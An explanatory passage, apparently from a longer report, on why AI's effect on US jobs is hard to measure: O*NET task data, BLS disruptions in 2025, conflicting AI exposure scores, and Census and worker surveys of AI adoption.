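O*NET, a Labor Department database, describes the tasks, skills and tools of more than 900 occupations but doesn't count the workers in them. Its descriptions are based largely on surveys of people who do the work. Researchers who estimate AI exposure often start from its task lists and judge which tasks AI could do.

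Those descriptions are based on limited and sometimes very old data. Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, report an average of 71 observations per occupation, all from a single point in time. The data for the least recently updated occupations date from 2006.

O*NET's designers also didn't build it to track change. If paralegals spent half their day searching documents in 2020 and now spend an hour on it because AI does the rest, their work has changed a great deal, perhaps before any law firm has cut a job. But O*NET could go on listing the old tasks with the old importance ratings for years, so it could miss early signs of AI's effects within jobs.

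### The firing and the shutdown

On August 1, 2025, BLS reported weak hiring for July and sharply lowered its figures for May and June. President Trump fired the agency's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. BLS named William Wiatrowski, a longtime official, as acting head, according to Axios' *Trump fires labor statistics chief after weak jobs report* (2025).

Trump alleged that the figures had been manipulated for political reasons (PBS News, *Trump fires Bureau of Labor Statistics commissioner after dismal employment report*, 2025). He called the report "rigged" but provided no evidence, according to Camino Gonzalez's *Trump fires labor data chief over disappointing jobs report* (2025). BLS has revised its payroll figures every month for decades. GAO later found that BLS had met its targets for the size of revisions in each fiscal year from 2020 to 2025, although BLS loosened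 one target during the pandemic.

HR Brew's *Economists call for more DOL data on AI's impact* mentions fears that the firing would further erode trust in the agency. Households and most employers choose whether to take part in these surveys, so a loss of trust could leave BLS with fewer responses as well as fewer readers. So far there is no clear evidence that the firing itself reduced response. BLS also lost some outside advice in 2025, when the Departments of Labor and Commerce eliminated three committees that had advised it on its data.

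The federal government shutdown from October 1 to November 12, 2025, stopped all work on the Current Population Survey. Nobody interviewed households for October, even after the shutdown ended, so the country has no official unemployment rate for that month. When interviewing resumed, the response rate was 64.0%, the lowest on record, according to BLS's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey*.

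BLS was still able to publish October's payroll figures, releasing them with November's in December, according to Treasury & Risk's *Question of Speed vs Accuracy of US Jobs Data Rekindled* (2025). Employers can look up an earlier month in their payroll records, whereas a household would have to remember what everyone was doing in a particular week.

The missing CPS data for October 2025 wouldn't have settled whether AI is displacing workers, but their absence complicates the methods that researchers use on small groups. BLS can't produce CPS estimates for the last quarter of 2025, which leaves a gap in the series for anyone who averages the data by quarter to get larger samples. Comparisons with the same month a year earlier are impossible for both October 2025 and October 2026.

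Twelve of the 14 outside experts GAO interviewed considered the monthly jobs report accurate enough for economic policy and business decisions, and the other two were neutral. Those decisions mostly depend on the state of the whole labor market, which a survey of 60,000 households can measure. The survey is less suited to showing whether junior programmers are losing jobs to AI, because they are a much smaller group.

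### Why the records are hard to link

Evidence of job losses at a single company can be scattered across several official sources. Suppose an insurance company employs 200 claims clerks, gives them an AI tool, and stops replacing those who quit. After a year, 30 have left. The company files no mass-layoff notice, and few of the 30 claim unemployment benefits, because they left by choice. If the company is in the payroll survey, BLS receives a slightly smaller headcount. LEHD records the 30 departures and the workers' ages, but not their occupations. The occupational survey may count fewer clerks the following year, but it doesn't record their ages. The CPS will probably miss the change, because each respondent represents more than 3,000 people.

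Combined, these records would show most of what happened, but separate institutions hold them. State agencies hold the unemployment insurance records, the Census Bureau maintains LEHD, BLS conducts the employer surveys, and the Internal Revenue Service has the tax files. Each has promised confidentiality to the people and companies in its records, which limits who may see those records and for what purpose.

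The files also count different things. The CPS counts someone with two jobs once, while the payroll survey counts both jobs. Federal and state laws define an employee differently, and some employers wrongly classify staff as contractors, so a worker may appear in one file but not another. States collect different information about people who claim benefits, which makes it difficult to build a national dataset even when the states' records have the same name.

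BLS staff tried to assess whether falling response rates had biased the payroll survey, partly by comparing it with more complete records. According to GAO, BLS did not publish the results, citing limitations that included trouble linking the survey to those records.

Matching CPS respondents to their LEHD records would add an employer and an earnings history to each person's age and occupation, but it would not enlarge the CPS sample, so a group of 40 young workers would still contain only 40 people. To study occupations with the full LEHD data, researchers would need employers to report each worker's occupation along with their pay.

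They would also need to know which employers use AI. The Census Bureau asks businesses about this in separate surveys, but Beech found that the bureau had not linked their answers to LEHD, even though it holds both sets of records.

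## Why do measures of a job's exposure to AI disagree?

Official records rarely show which employers use AI, so many researchers compare occupations by exposure score instead. These scores can differ widely for the same job. Some estimate what AI could do, while others count what people already do with it. Even raters who apply the same rule to the same task often disagree. An economist who switches scores may therefore compare different groups of workers.

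### How a score is built

Researchers usually split an occupation into the tasks that O\*NET lists for it. They rate how much AI could help with each task, then combine the ratings into one number for the occupation.

The most widely used scores come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, a preprint by a team led from OpenAI that a journal published in 2024. They rated tasks in 1,016 occupations. A task counts as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality of the result. They labeled each task in one of three ways:

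- E1 means that a chatbot could save that much time on its own.
- E2 means that it could do so only with extra software built around the language model.
- E0 means neither.

Eloundou's team published three scores, α, β and ζ, which give E2 tasks no weight, half weight and full weight respectively. An invented occupation with ten equally important tasks, of which three are E1, four are E2 and three are E0, would score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on them.

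| Score | Rule | Invented occupation | US workers with about half or more of their tasks exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | E1 | 0.3 | 3% |
| β | E1 + 0.5 × E2 | 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5 | 19% |
| ζ | E1 + E2 | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | 49% |

The last column gives the paper's own estimates for the whole workforce. The same set of ratings can yield an estimate of 3% or 49% for the share of American workers in highly exposed jobs.

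The choice can also change which of two jobs ranks higher. Suppose two occupations have ten tasks each. One has three E1 tasks and no E2 tasks, and the other has one E1 task and six E2 tasks. The first is more exposed on α (0.3 against 0.1), but the second is more exposed on ζ (0.7 against 0.3). In a study that groups occupations by exposure, this reversal can move workers from the "exposed" group to the comparison group.

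Task weighting also affects exposure scores. O\*NET marks some tasks as core and others as supplemental, and Eloundou and colleagues count core tasks twice in their occupation scores. If only the three E1 tasks in the invented occupation were core, its β score would rise from 0.5 to 0.62. If only the three E0 tasks were core, it would fall to 0.38. When Eloundou and colleagues left out this kind of weighting, barbers came out as fairly exposed.

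### Raters disagree

*GPTs are GPTs* had both people and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rate the tasks. The two sets of ratings agreed much more on whether AI could ever help with a task (ζ, which combines E1 and E2) than on whether a chatbot could do so alone (E1). The correlation between them was 0.65 for ζ but only 0.22 for E1, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task was E1 81% of the time, but they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance, because each gave that label to only about 15% of tasks.

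The human raters knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations. They mostly rated general activities without knowing which jobs these belonged to. One such activity is "Execute sales or other financial transactions", which O\*NET lists both for online merchants, who do it on a computer, and for casino cashiers, who hand over cash in person. Eloundou and colleagues collected more ratings for specific jobs where the disagreement was large, and warn that no set of ratings is definitive.

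Other researchers start from different evidence. Edward Felten and colleagues compared the abilities an occupation requires with what AI systems had shown they could do. Michael Webb looked for overlap between job tasks and the text of patents. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne judged by hand whether computers could take over each occupation in a sample, then used a statistical model to extend those judgments to the rest. Avi Goldfarb and colleagues used job postings to study how widely machine learning had spread. Postings can show which skills employers want, but a company that buys an AI tool for its existing staff may never advertise for anyone to use it.

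### Counting conversations

AI companies can see what people ask their chatbots to do, so researchers can use those records instead of guessing what AI might be good for. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) describe a measure called observed exposure, which they created for Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. The measure combines ratings of what language models could do with records of what people use Claude for, and gives extra weight to automated and work-related uses.

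The result is far lower than the theoretical scores. According to Anthropic's *Labor market impacts*, the web version of the same study, language models could by the β measure help with 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations and 90% in office and administrative ones, but people used Claude for only a fraction of those tasks.

In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft similarly used 200,000 anonymized conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot to score how applicable AI is to each occupation. They based the scores on the work activities that a language model identified Copilot as helping with or performing in each conversation. Across occupations, the scores had a correlation of 0.73 with those from *GPTs are GPTs*.

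That is fairly close agreement, but it weakens for individual tasks. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared usage on Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot with a survey of workers. No two of the four sources correlated above 0.4 on which tasks people use AI for. Errors in individual tasks can partly cancel out when researchers average them over an occupation, so two measures may give accountants similar scores but differ on which accounting tasks AI does.

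Bick and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to missing information about the user. A lawyer drafting a contract and a scientist writing a paper may both ask a chatbot to edit their sentences. The software that classifies these conversations usually has no data on the users' occupations, so it tends to file both under a general heading such as editing. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were classified as "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that task. In most jobs, editing is part of a larger task, such as preparing a report. The error can make editors look more exposed than they are, and make lawyers and scientists look less exposed.

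The conversations also come only from people who use that chatbot. If programmers prefer Claude and office managers prefer Copilot, each company's data will make a different occupation look exposed. None of the logs include people who don't use AI.

### Automation and augmentation

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, also sorts conversations by how the user and Claude divide the work. Anthropic counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a whole task or only passes back error messages until the result works. It counts a conversation as augmentation if the user improves a draft together with Claude, asks for an explanation, or has Claude check their own work.

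The balance between automation and augmentation can shift within months. In a report covering August to November 2025, Anthropic found that augmentation was again more common on Claude's consumer site, after automation had overtaken it in the previous report.

These labels describe conversations and relate only loosely to jobs. A programmer who has Claude write a routine test and spends the saved hour on design has automated a task without losing any work. A manager who spends an hour improving a market analysis with Claude would count as augmented, even if a junior analyst used to write such analyses and the manager no longer needs to hire one. Anthropic also cannot see what happens after the conversation ends, such as whether the user threw the answer away.

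A conversation about a task also doesn't prove that Claude did it well. In its January 2026 report, Anthropic therefore adjusted its estimates for Claude's success rate, which fell as tasks got longer, and for each task's importance to the job. On this measure, Claude could do large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects.

In April 2026, Anthropic began surveying users about how much of their work AI could do. Their estimates were higher than the observed exposure of their occupations, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026). Respondents may know about uses that don't appear in the logs, but people who answer a Claude survey are also likely to be unusually keen on AI.

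### Asking workers

The survey that Bick and colleagues used avoids some of these problems, because it includes people who don't use AI and records everyone's occupation. Each worker saw a list of the ten most important tasks in their occupation and reported which ones they did and which of those they used generative AI for. The survey ran four times between August 2025 and May 2026, with about 5,000 people each time, including some without jobs.

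They then checked how well six exposure scores matched the share of workers in each occupation who used generative AI.

| Exposure score | What it draws on | Correlation with surveyed use |
|---|---|---|
| Felten (2021) | Abilities the job requires | 0.73 |
| Eloundou and colleagues, ζ | Ratings of tasks, E2 counted in full | 0.70 |
| Eloundou and colleagues, β | Ratings of tasks, E2 counted at half | 0.63 |
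| Webb (2020) | Patents | 0.48 |
| Eloundou and colleagues, α | Ratings of tasks, E1 only | 0.21 |
| Brynjolfsson (2018) | Suitability for machine learning | 0.08 |

The best of these scores account for about half of the differences in AI use between occupations. The weakest is from 2018, before chatbots like ChatGPT existed, so its poor result isn't surprising.

Clerical jobs had some of the largest gaps between predicted and reported use. Based on the ζ score, 54% of receptionists and information clerks were expected to use generative AI, but fewer than 8% did. For bank tellers the figures were 52% and 18%, and for customer service representatives 61% and 30%. Bick's team suggests that these workers may have weaker technical skills or face privacy rules. In some other occupations, use was higher than predicted. About 61% of construction equipment operators reported using generative AI,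 three times the predicted share.

That last figure may be partly due to chance. The comparison includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents, and an estimate of 61% from 20 people has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. The largest gaps among hundreds of occupations also tend to involve the least accurate estimates. The clerical pattern is more convincing because it appears in several similar jobs.

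But low use by clerical workers doesn't show that their jobs are safe. If a bank installs an AI system to answer customers' calls, its remaining representatives may never use it, and the people it replaced will no longer be in the survey as representatives. Customer service workers rank among the most exposed on Anthropic's measure, which gives more weight to fully automated use by businesses, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption*. The survey and the Anthropic measure could both be right, since the survey covers workers' own use of AI and Anthropic's measure also includes what companies use AI to do without them.

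Even a perfectly accurate score for an occupation would reveal little about a particular worker in it, because occupation explains less than a fifth of the variation in whether individual workers use generative AI. In many occupations, at least a fifth of workers use it and more than half don't. A study that treats all accountants as equally exposed averages over people who work in very different ways.

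### The jobs people worry about most

Torsten Slok, the Apollo economist, compared five of these measures in *How Exposed Is Your Job to AI?* (July 2026). He found that they agreed about jobs with low exposure, such as hairdressers and dancers, but disagreed "wildly" about highly exposed ones, such as tax preparers, telemarketers and mathematicians. He adds that the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, came to a similar conclusion. Earlier work by the lab's Martha Gimbel and colleagues, which Brookings cites, also found that many occupations rank differently on exposure than on usage.

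Slok's explanation is that these jobs combine many tasks, only some of which AI can do. A tax preparer fills in forms, but also has to decide how to treat an unusual expense and persuade clients to find their receipts. A measure that gives more weight to the forms will produce a higher exposure score.

Arithmetic could also explain part of the pattern. His five measures include both theoretical scores and scores based on usage. Suppose people in every occupation used AI for a third of what it could do. A hairdresser might then score 0.06 on theory and 0.02 on usage, a gap of 0.04, while a tax preparer scored 0.9 and 0.3, a gap of 0.6. The measures would seem to disagree far more about tax preparers, even though they ranked every occupation in the same order. Differences in ranking matter more than differences in level for a study that only needs to sort occupations into groups.

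Two measures can give the same job very different scores because they measure different things. Slides from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago list telemarketers at 99% on Frey and Osborne's measure of computerization risk and 40% on a measure of AI applicability. The first is about computers taking over the job and the second is about AI helping with parts of it, so the two scores are compatible. But a headline writer could call either one the job's "AI risk".

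One response to the disagreement is to combine the measures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, published in August 2026, sort occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. According to the trade publication TechInformed, they draw on three theoretical measures and two based on Claude and Copilot usage, and put 206 detailed occupations in the very high category.

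Combining scores has some support. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Morgan Frank and colleagues, who found that individual scores were only weakly correlated and that some even pointed in opposite directions. No single score predicted the risk of unemployment well, but a weighted combination accounted for about 30% of the variation between occupations. Combining scores can't remove errors that they share, though. For example, two chatbot measures that lack data on users' occupations may assign the same editing work to the wrong occupation, and averaging them wouldn't correct the mistake.

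Researchers can also repeat an analysis with several exposure scores. *AI and Jobs* (2025), from the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, used five. If a finding holds with each score, the disagreement between scores matters less for that finding.

### Scores age

*GPTs are GPTs* rated tasks against the language models of early 2023. An AI agent with a web browser can now do many tasks that needed special software then. In the invented occupation with ten tasks, if progress turned all four E2 tasks into E1 tasks, α would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 and β from 0.5 to 0.7, even though the job itself had not changed. ζ would stay at 0.7 until AI could also help with the remaining three tasks.

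Lund and colleagues, who work at the research arm of the AI company Cohere, estimate that leading models scored 26% higher on an index of AI capabilities in 2026 than GPT-4 did when the original ratings were made. The index has no fixed relation to the tasks in people's jobs, so this doesn't mean 26% more tasks are exposed. Lund and colleagues are more concerned that policy analysts keep using the 2023 ratings without mentioning their age.

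Rating the tasks again with a newer model doesn't resolve the disagreement. Yin and colleagues tried it with three, using the original rules, and found that average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 depending on the model, as Lund's team reports. The models disagreed most about supervisors and jobs that mix mental and physical work. Because the three models were of roughly the same generation, progress in AI can't explain most of the gap. Much of it must come from how each model interprets the rules.

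A single model can also give the same task different labels. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, updated the definitions for 2026 AI agents and had language models label 18,796 combinations of occupation and task. When they changed only the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, more than 20% of the labels changed. When they gave the models news articles and research summaries about what AI can do, the same change altered fewer than 1.6% of the labels.

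More consistent ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, since a model could repeat the same mistake every time. Mouchel and colleagues also point out that their ratings with evidence came closer to how people use Claude. But if employers are slow to adopt AI, a score for what AI could do should be higher than current use, so a closer match isn't clear proof that the ratings are better.

They want researchers to update the scores regularly, but this complicates studies that follow employment over several years. If the scores change each year, workers can move between the exposed and comparison groups without changing jobs, and that alone will change the groups' employment. Keeping the scores fixed avoids this, but they then describe an old version of AI. A researcher can limit the problem by keeping the groups fixed and checking whether newer scores lead to the same result.

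### A high score is not a forecast of job loss

*GPTs are GPTs* counts a task as exposed if AI would at least halve the time it takes, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that AI can do 70% of a job. If the ten tasks in the invented occupation each take the same amount of time, halving the seven exposed ones would save 35% of working hours. A chatbot alone, which helps with only three tasks, would save 15%. These are minimums, because AI could save more than half the time on some tasks, but a person would still have to do the rest of the work.

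Employers still have to adopt AI tools, and customers may buy more of what exposed workers produce. Eloundou and colleagues explicitly did not try to separate work that AI would make more valuable from work that it would replace, and the BLS categories don't either. TechInformed notes that BLS puts both customer service representatives and web developers in its top category, but projects that employment by 2035 will fall 5% for customer service representatives and grow nearly 4% for web developers.

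Older forecasts show that a risk score can predict job losses badly. *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a Chicago Fed paper by Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), compares such forecasts with employment from 2019 to 2024. Forklift drivers and similar operators had a 93% risk of computerization on Frey and Osborne's measure, but the Chicago Fed slides show that their employment grew 28%. Roofers' helpers had a 72% risk and their employment fell 42%, but AI can hardly be the reason, because their AI applicability was only 1%. Both are extreme cases, taken from the slides' list of the largest gains and losses among 36 high-risk occupations.

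Telemarketers fit the forecast best, since their employment fell by half over five years. But the score doesn't measure how much of that fall AI caused, and ChatGPT did not exist for more than half of the period.

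## How much is known about which employers use AI, and for what?

An exposure score can't show whether a particular employer uses AI. Researchers rely mostly on surveys to find out, and the results vary widely. In November 2025, about 17% of US businesses told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks, while 41% of workers in another survey said they used it for their jobs. The New York Times' *A.I. Is Reshaping the Economy. Good Luck Measuring How* reports that researchers can't agree even on how many companies use AI.

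Much of this disagreement comes from counting different things. A more serious problem is that the government collects little regular data on how much employers use AI, and doesn't link it to their employees' jobs and pay.

### What the Census Bureau asks

The main official source is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). The Census Bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million businesses with employees, splits it into six groups, and contacts a different group every two weeks, so each business receives the questionnaire every 12 weeks for a year. Businesses report, among other things, whether they used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expect to within six months.

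In the two weeks to November 1, 2026, 25.0% of businesses used AI, up from 17.3% a year earlier, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the bureau's figures by the consultant Kent Applied. Businesses have predicted this growth fairly well. At the start of 2025, around 9% planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption at the end of June matched those plans. The following winter, businesses' answers implied a rate of 22% within six months, and the actual rate was just under that by July 2026.

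Participation is voluntary, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) puts the response rate at around 10% between November 2025 and February 2026. That still came to about 117,000 businesses, so chance has little effect on the national figure. The larger risk is that AI users are more or less likely to respond than other businesses. A measured adoption rate of 18% could reflect a true rate of 10% if AI users were twice as likely to respond, or 31% if they were half as likely. The bureau can adjust for known differences, such as size and industry, but not easily for enthusiasm about technology.

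### Three versions of one question

In 2023, the Census Bureau began asking whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). In November 2025, the bureau changed the question to ask whether a business used AI in "any of its business functions", and the rate jumped to about 18%.

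A furniture maker that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could truthfully have answered no in October and yes in December, so the jump doesn't show that adoption nearly doubled. The increase was even larger among companies with at least 250 employees, from about 12% reporting AI use in September 2025 to about 30% in February 2026, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026). These figures don't show how much of the increase came from the new wording.

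The question changed again on October 19, 2026. Following an executive order, the bureau now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and notes that the earlier term was artificial intelligence. It also replaced the examples that help businesses decide what counts. The old list included machine learning and voice recognition, while the new one includes "generative SI" for marketing or coding and "SI-powered forecasting or pricing".

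So far, this change has had no obvious effect on the adoption rate, which was 24.6% in the last survey with the old wording and 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. But more businesses now say they don't know whether they use AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) put that share at 13.9% and noted that no one had established a link to the renaming. If half of those businesses do use AI, the true adoption rate is about 32%, not 25%.

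### What a yes leaves out

Beech criticizes the survey because its yes-or-no question doesn't capture how, or how much, a business uses AI. The owner of a plumbing company who pays for one chatbot subscription to write quotes answers yes, and so does a bank that has rebuilt its customer service department around AI agents. If the bank had started with a single subscription, it would have answered yes both before and after the rebuilding. The adoption rate could therefore level off even as AI's effect on work kept growing.

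The Census Bureau has twice added a longer set of questions, in the winter of 2023–24 and again two years later. Among businesses using AI in the second round, 52% used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in information technology. Most used it in three or fewer business functions. Where workers used generative AI, the most common task by far was writing or editing, at 85%. Two-thirds of the businesses using AI reported that it only helped people with their tasks. Among those that had replaced some tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number.

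*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that businesses using AI in more functions, and investing more in changing their operations around it, were more likely to report that it had reduced their employment. It reports no such link for the range of tasks in which workers used AI, once the other two factors were taken into account. This is only a correlation, and a company already planning to shrink might invest in AI for that reason. But it suggests that the plumber and the bank belong in separate groups, which the regular two-week question can't distinguish.

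The bureau's Annual Business Survey has more detailed questions about technology, but they change from one edition to the next, which makes it hard to follow one company's adoption over several years. The 2018 edition covered five technologies, including machine vision and automated guided vehicles, which carry goods around factories and warehouses. The 2023 edition asked whether adopting technology had changed the number or skills of a business's workers. According to Beech, that edition didn't distinguish between kinds of AI and automation, so a supermarket that installed self-checkout machines could give the same answer as a law firm that bought a drafting tool.

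Spending would measure the scale of AI use better than a yes-or-no question, since a subscription costs far less than rebuilding a department. But the Census Bureau planned to drop software from the capital spending details in another survey, the Annual Integrated Economic Survey, starting with survey year 2025. The Foundation for American Innovation objected in its *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* and asked the bureau to add a separate item for AI spending. The British government already publishes more detail. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, from its Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, covers the percentage of staff using AI, how often businesses use it, and what they spend.

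### Counting firms and counting workers

Even with a perfect yes-or-no question, the adoption rate would depend on whether large companies counted for more than small ones. In a hypothetical economy, 100 firms employ 1,000 people, and ten of those firms use AI and employ 50 people each. The adoption rate is 10% if every firm counts equally, but 50% if firms are weighted by number of employees.

| Invented economy | Firms | Workers they employ |
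|---|---|---|
| Use AI | 10 | 500 |
| Do not use AI | 90 | 500 |
| Adoption rate | 10% | 50% |

Adoption is 10% by firm and 50% by worker. The first figure describes the typical business, and the second is the share of workers whose employer uses AI. The share who personally use it may be smaller. If one in five people at the ten firms that have adopted AI used it, that would be 10% of all workers.

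Weighting by employment raises the adoption rate substantially because large companies are more likely to use AI. By early October 2026, about 41% of businesses with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 21% of those with five to nine. In the winter survey of 2025–26, 18% of firms used AI, but the rate was 32% when weighted by employment. *AI Adoption in America*, by McElheran, Li and colleagues, found a larger ratio between the two rates in the 2018 Annual Business Survey. Fewer than 6% of firms used any of the five technologies, but the employment-weighted rate was just over 18%.

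A journalist who compares an unweighted rate of AI use from one survey with a weighted rate from another could report a sharp rise or fall that never happened.

### Why workers report more AI use than employers

University and Federal Reserve economists ask workers in the online Real-Time Population Survey, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The share who said yes was 40.7% in November 2025 and 45.2% in May 2026, according to *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026).

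Weighting explains much of the gap between this survey and the Census Bureau's. Large employers have more workers, so they count for more in a survey of workers. Weighting the Census Bureau's figure by employment raises it from 18% to 32%, which closes 14 of the 23 points between the two surveys in late 2025.

Some of the rest probably comes from workers using AI without their employer's involvement. In the Census Bureau's own survey, 23% of businesses reported that workers used AI in their tasks, but only 18% reported using it in a business function. At least 5% of businesses therefore had workers using AI but didn't report using it in a business function. The true share is higher, because some businesses used AI in a business function but had no workers using it for tasks, as might happen in a store where software sets prices automatically.

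The answers also depend on the time period. The Census Bureau asks about the past two weeks, while the question to workers has no time limit, so someone who uses a chatbot every few months can answer yes. In a Gallup poll of 23,717 employees in February 2026, half used AI at some point during the year but only 28% used it daily or weekly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* (2026).

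The surveys also cover different people. A survey of employer businesses leaves out workers who are government employees or self-employed with no staff. The person who fills in the form for a company of 2,000 people may not know how every department uses AI.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)* includes predictive analytics and voice recognition in its definition of AI, while the worker survey covers only generative AI. The broader definition should raise the BTOS figure relative to the worker survey's, so the difference in definitions doesn't explain why the BTOS figure is lower.

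Worker surveys can miss AI that employers use behind the scenes, because workers may not know about it. The people who answer the Real-Time Population Survey may also be more comfortable with technology than most, because they are recruited from a commercial panel of people who take online surveys for money. Bick and colleagues weight the answers to match the workforce and report that their figures for ChatGPT use are close to those from a survey that picked addresses at random, which eases this concern.

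The latest result, from August 2026, is harder to interpret. The share of workers using generative AI fell by almost 5 points to 40.5%, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. Earlier rounds included about 3,500 workers each, and chance alone would rarely produce so large a fall in samples of that size. The mix of respondents may have changed for some other reason, or the fall may be seasonal. The series, published in Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, is not seasonally adjusted, and teachers, for example, may have less use for AI in August.

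Other sources give higher rates for companies. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that "more than half of all businesses" were paying for AI in September 2026, but that figure comes from customers of Ramp, an expense-management company. SIEPR points out that Ramp's customers are not a representative sample and include too many technology firms.

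| Who provides the data | What counts as AI use | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses, Census Bureau | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 18% of firms, 32% weighted by employment (winter 2025–26) |
| US workers, Real-Time Population Survey | Using generative AI for their job | 41% (November 2025), 45% (May 2026), 41% (August 2026) |
| US employees, Gallup | Any use at work during the year | 50%, with 28% using it daily or weekly (February 2026) |
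| Executives in four countries | Active use by the firm | 69% (published February 2026) |
| Ramp customers | Paying for an AI product or service | Over 50% (September 2026) |

All these measures count people or companies that use AI, however little they use it. Worker surveys can also measure time spent using it. Workers used generative AI for 6.3% of their work hours in May 2026 and 5.3% in August. The executives who used AI averaged about an hour and a half a week. These figures make it more plausible that AI has had only a small effect on total employment so far, although they miss AI systems that work without a person operating them.

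### The missing link to jobs and pay

The Census Bureau has asked many businesses whether they use AI, and through the LEHD program it holds quarterly earnings records for most of the country's workers. Beech found that the bureau has not linked the two. No one has linked the survey answers to the job advertisements in the National Labor Exchange, a large public database. A researcher can therefore see that AI adoption rose and employment fell in banking, but not whether the banks that adopted AI were the ones that cut jobs.

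The bureau might already be able to match the records by Employer Identification Number, a federal tax number. It uses these numbers to choose businesses for BTOS and ties each response to one, and employers also use them when they report payroll. If a 300-person accounting firm first reported using AI in March, a researcher with linked records could follow its headcount and pay for the two years before and after, separately for younger and older staff, and compare them with those of similar firms that still didn't use AI.

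Researchers in other countries have linked workers' answers about AI to other records. SIEPR describes a large Danish study that connected workers' AI use to their employers and found changes in tasks but not yet in employment, hours or earnings. Bick and colleagues mention a 2024 survey of German workers that researchers linked to administrative records.

Linked records would still have serious gaps. LEHD doesn't record occupations. A business stays in the BTOS sample for only a year, so if it already used AI when it joined, the records wouldn't show when it started. A large company may have several tax numbers and give a different answer for each one. Companies that adopt AI also differ from those that don't, as the GitHub Copilot buyers did.

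Even so, linked records could cover far more employers than the Copilot study did, including small ones, because about 117,000 businesses responded in one winter. Adding the longer questions about business functions and investment would also let researchers compare light users with heavy ones.

### Employers' own accounts of job cuts

Without that link, the most direct evidence comes from asking employers how AI affected their staff numbers, as the Census Bureau did in both rounds of its longer survey.

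| Effect of AI on the business's employment over six months | Winter 2023–24 | Winter 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Decreased | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

These are probably shares of the firms using AI, though Tabarrok treats them as shares of all firms. Only about 5% of firms used AI in the first round, so his reading would mean that nearly every one of them saw employment rise or fall. If they are shares of AI users, AI reduced employment at about 2% of the 18% of firms that used it in the second round, or roughly one in 280 of all firms.

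The number of businesses reporting increases or decreases doesn't show how many jobs were added or lost, because a dental office that hires one receptionist counts the same as a bank that cuts 5,000 clerks. A manager who has stopped replacing workers who leave may also answer "no change".

Public announcements give a very different impression. In June 2026, Outlook Business reported in a headline cited by SIEPR that AI had overtaken all other reasons for job cuts. The New York Times reports that, by some measures, AI may already have destroyed tens of thousands of jobs. A loss of that size could easily fall within the margin of error of the monthly payroll figures.

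Counts of job cuts by stated reason are only as reliable as the reasons companies give. Brookings pointed out that executives have an incentive to attribute cuts to AI, because it sounds better than admitting they overhired. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has accused technology companies of "AI-washing" their layoffs, and the investor Marc Andreessen has called AI a "silver bullet excuse", according to headlines that SIEPR cites. Both men have money at stake in AI's reputation, so their claims deserve some skepticism too.

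SIEPR adds that some companies seem to be cutting staff to free up cash for AI investments. An executive could honestly blame AI for those layoffs, but they aren't displacement, because AI isn't doing the work of the people who left. A count of cuts "due to AI" may include both these layoffs and those where AI took over the work.

Other employers may have reasons to keep quiet. A company that announces it has replaced 200 clerks with software risks bad publicity and may alarm its remaining staff, whose help it needs to make the software work. A company that shrinks by leaving jobs unfilled has no layoff to announce. Public statements could therefore exaggerate AI's role in layoffs while missing much of its effect on hiring.

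Answers to a confidential survey should be less affected by publicity. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to reduce employment by an average of 0.7%, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. At a company of 1,000 people, the executives' forecast would mean seven fewer jobs, a reduction the company could make without laying anyone off.

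## What does the Stanford payroll study show, and how far can it be trusted?

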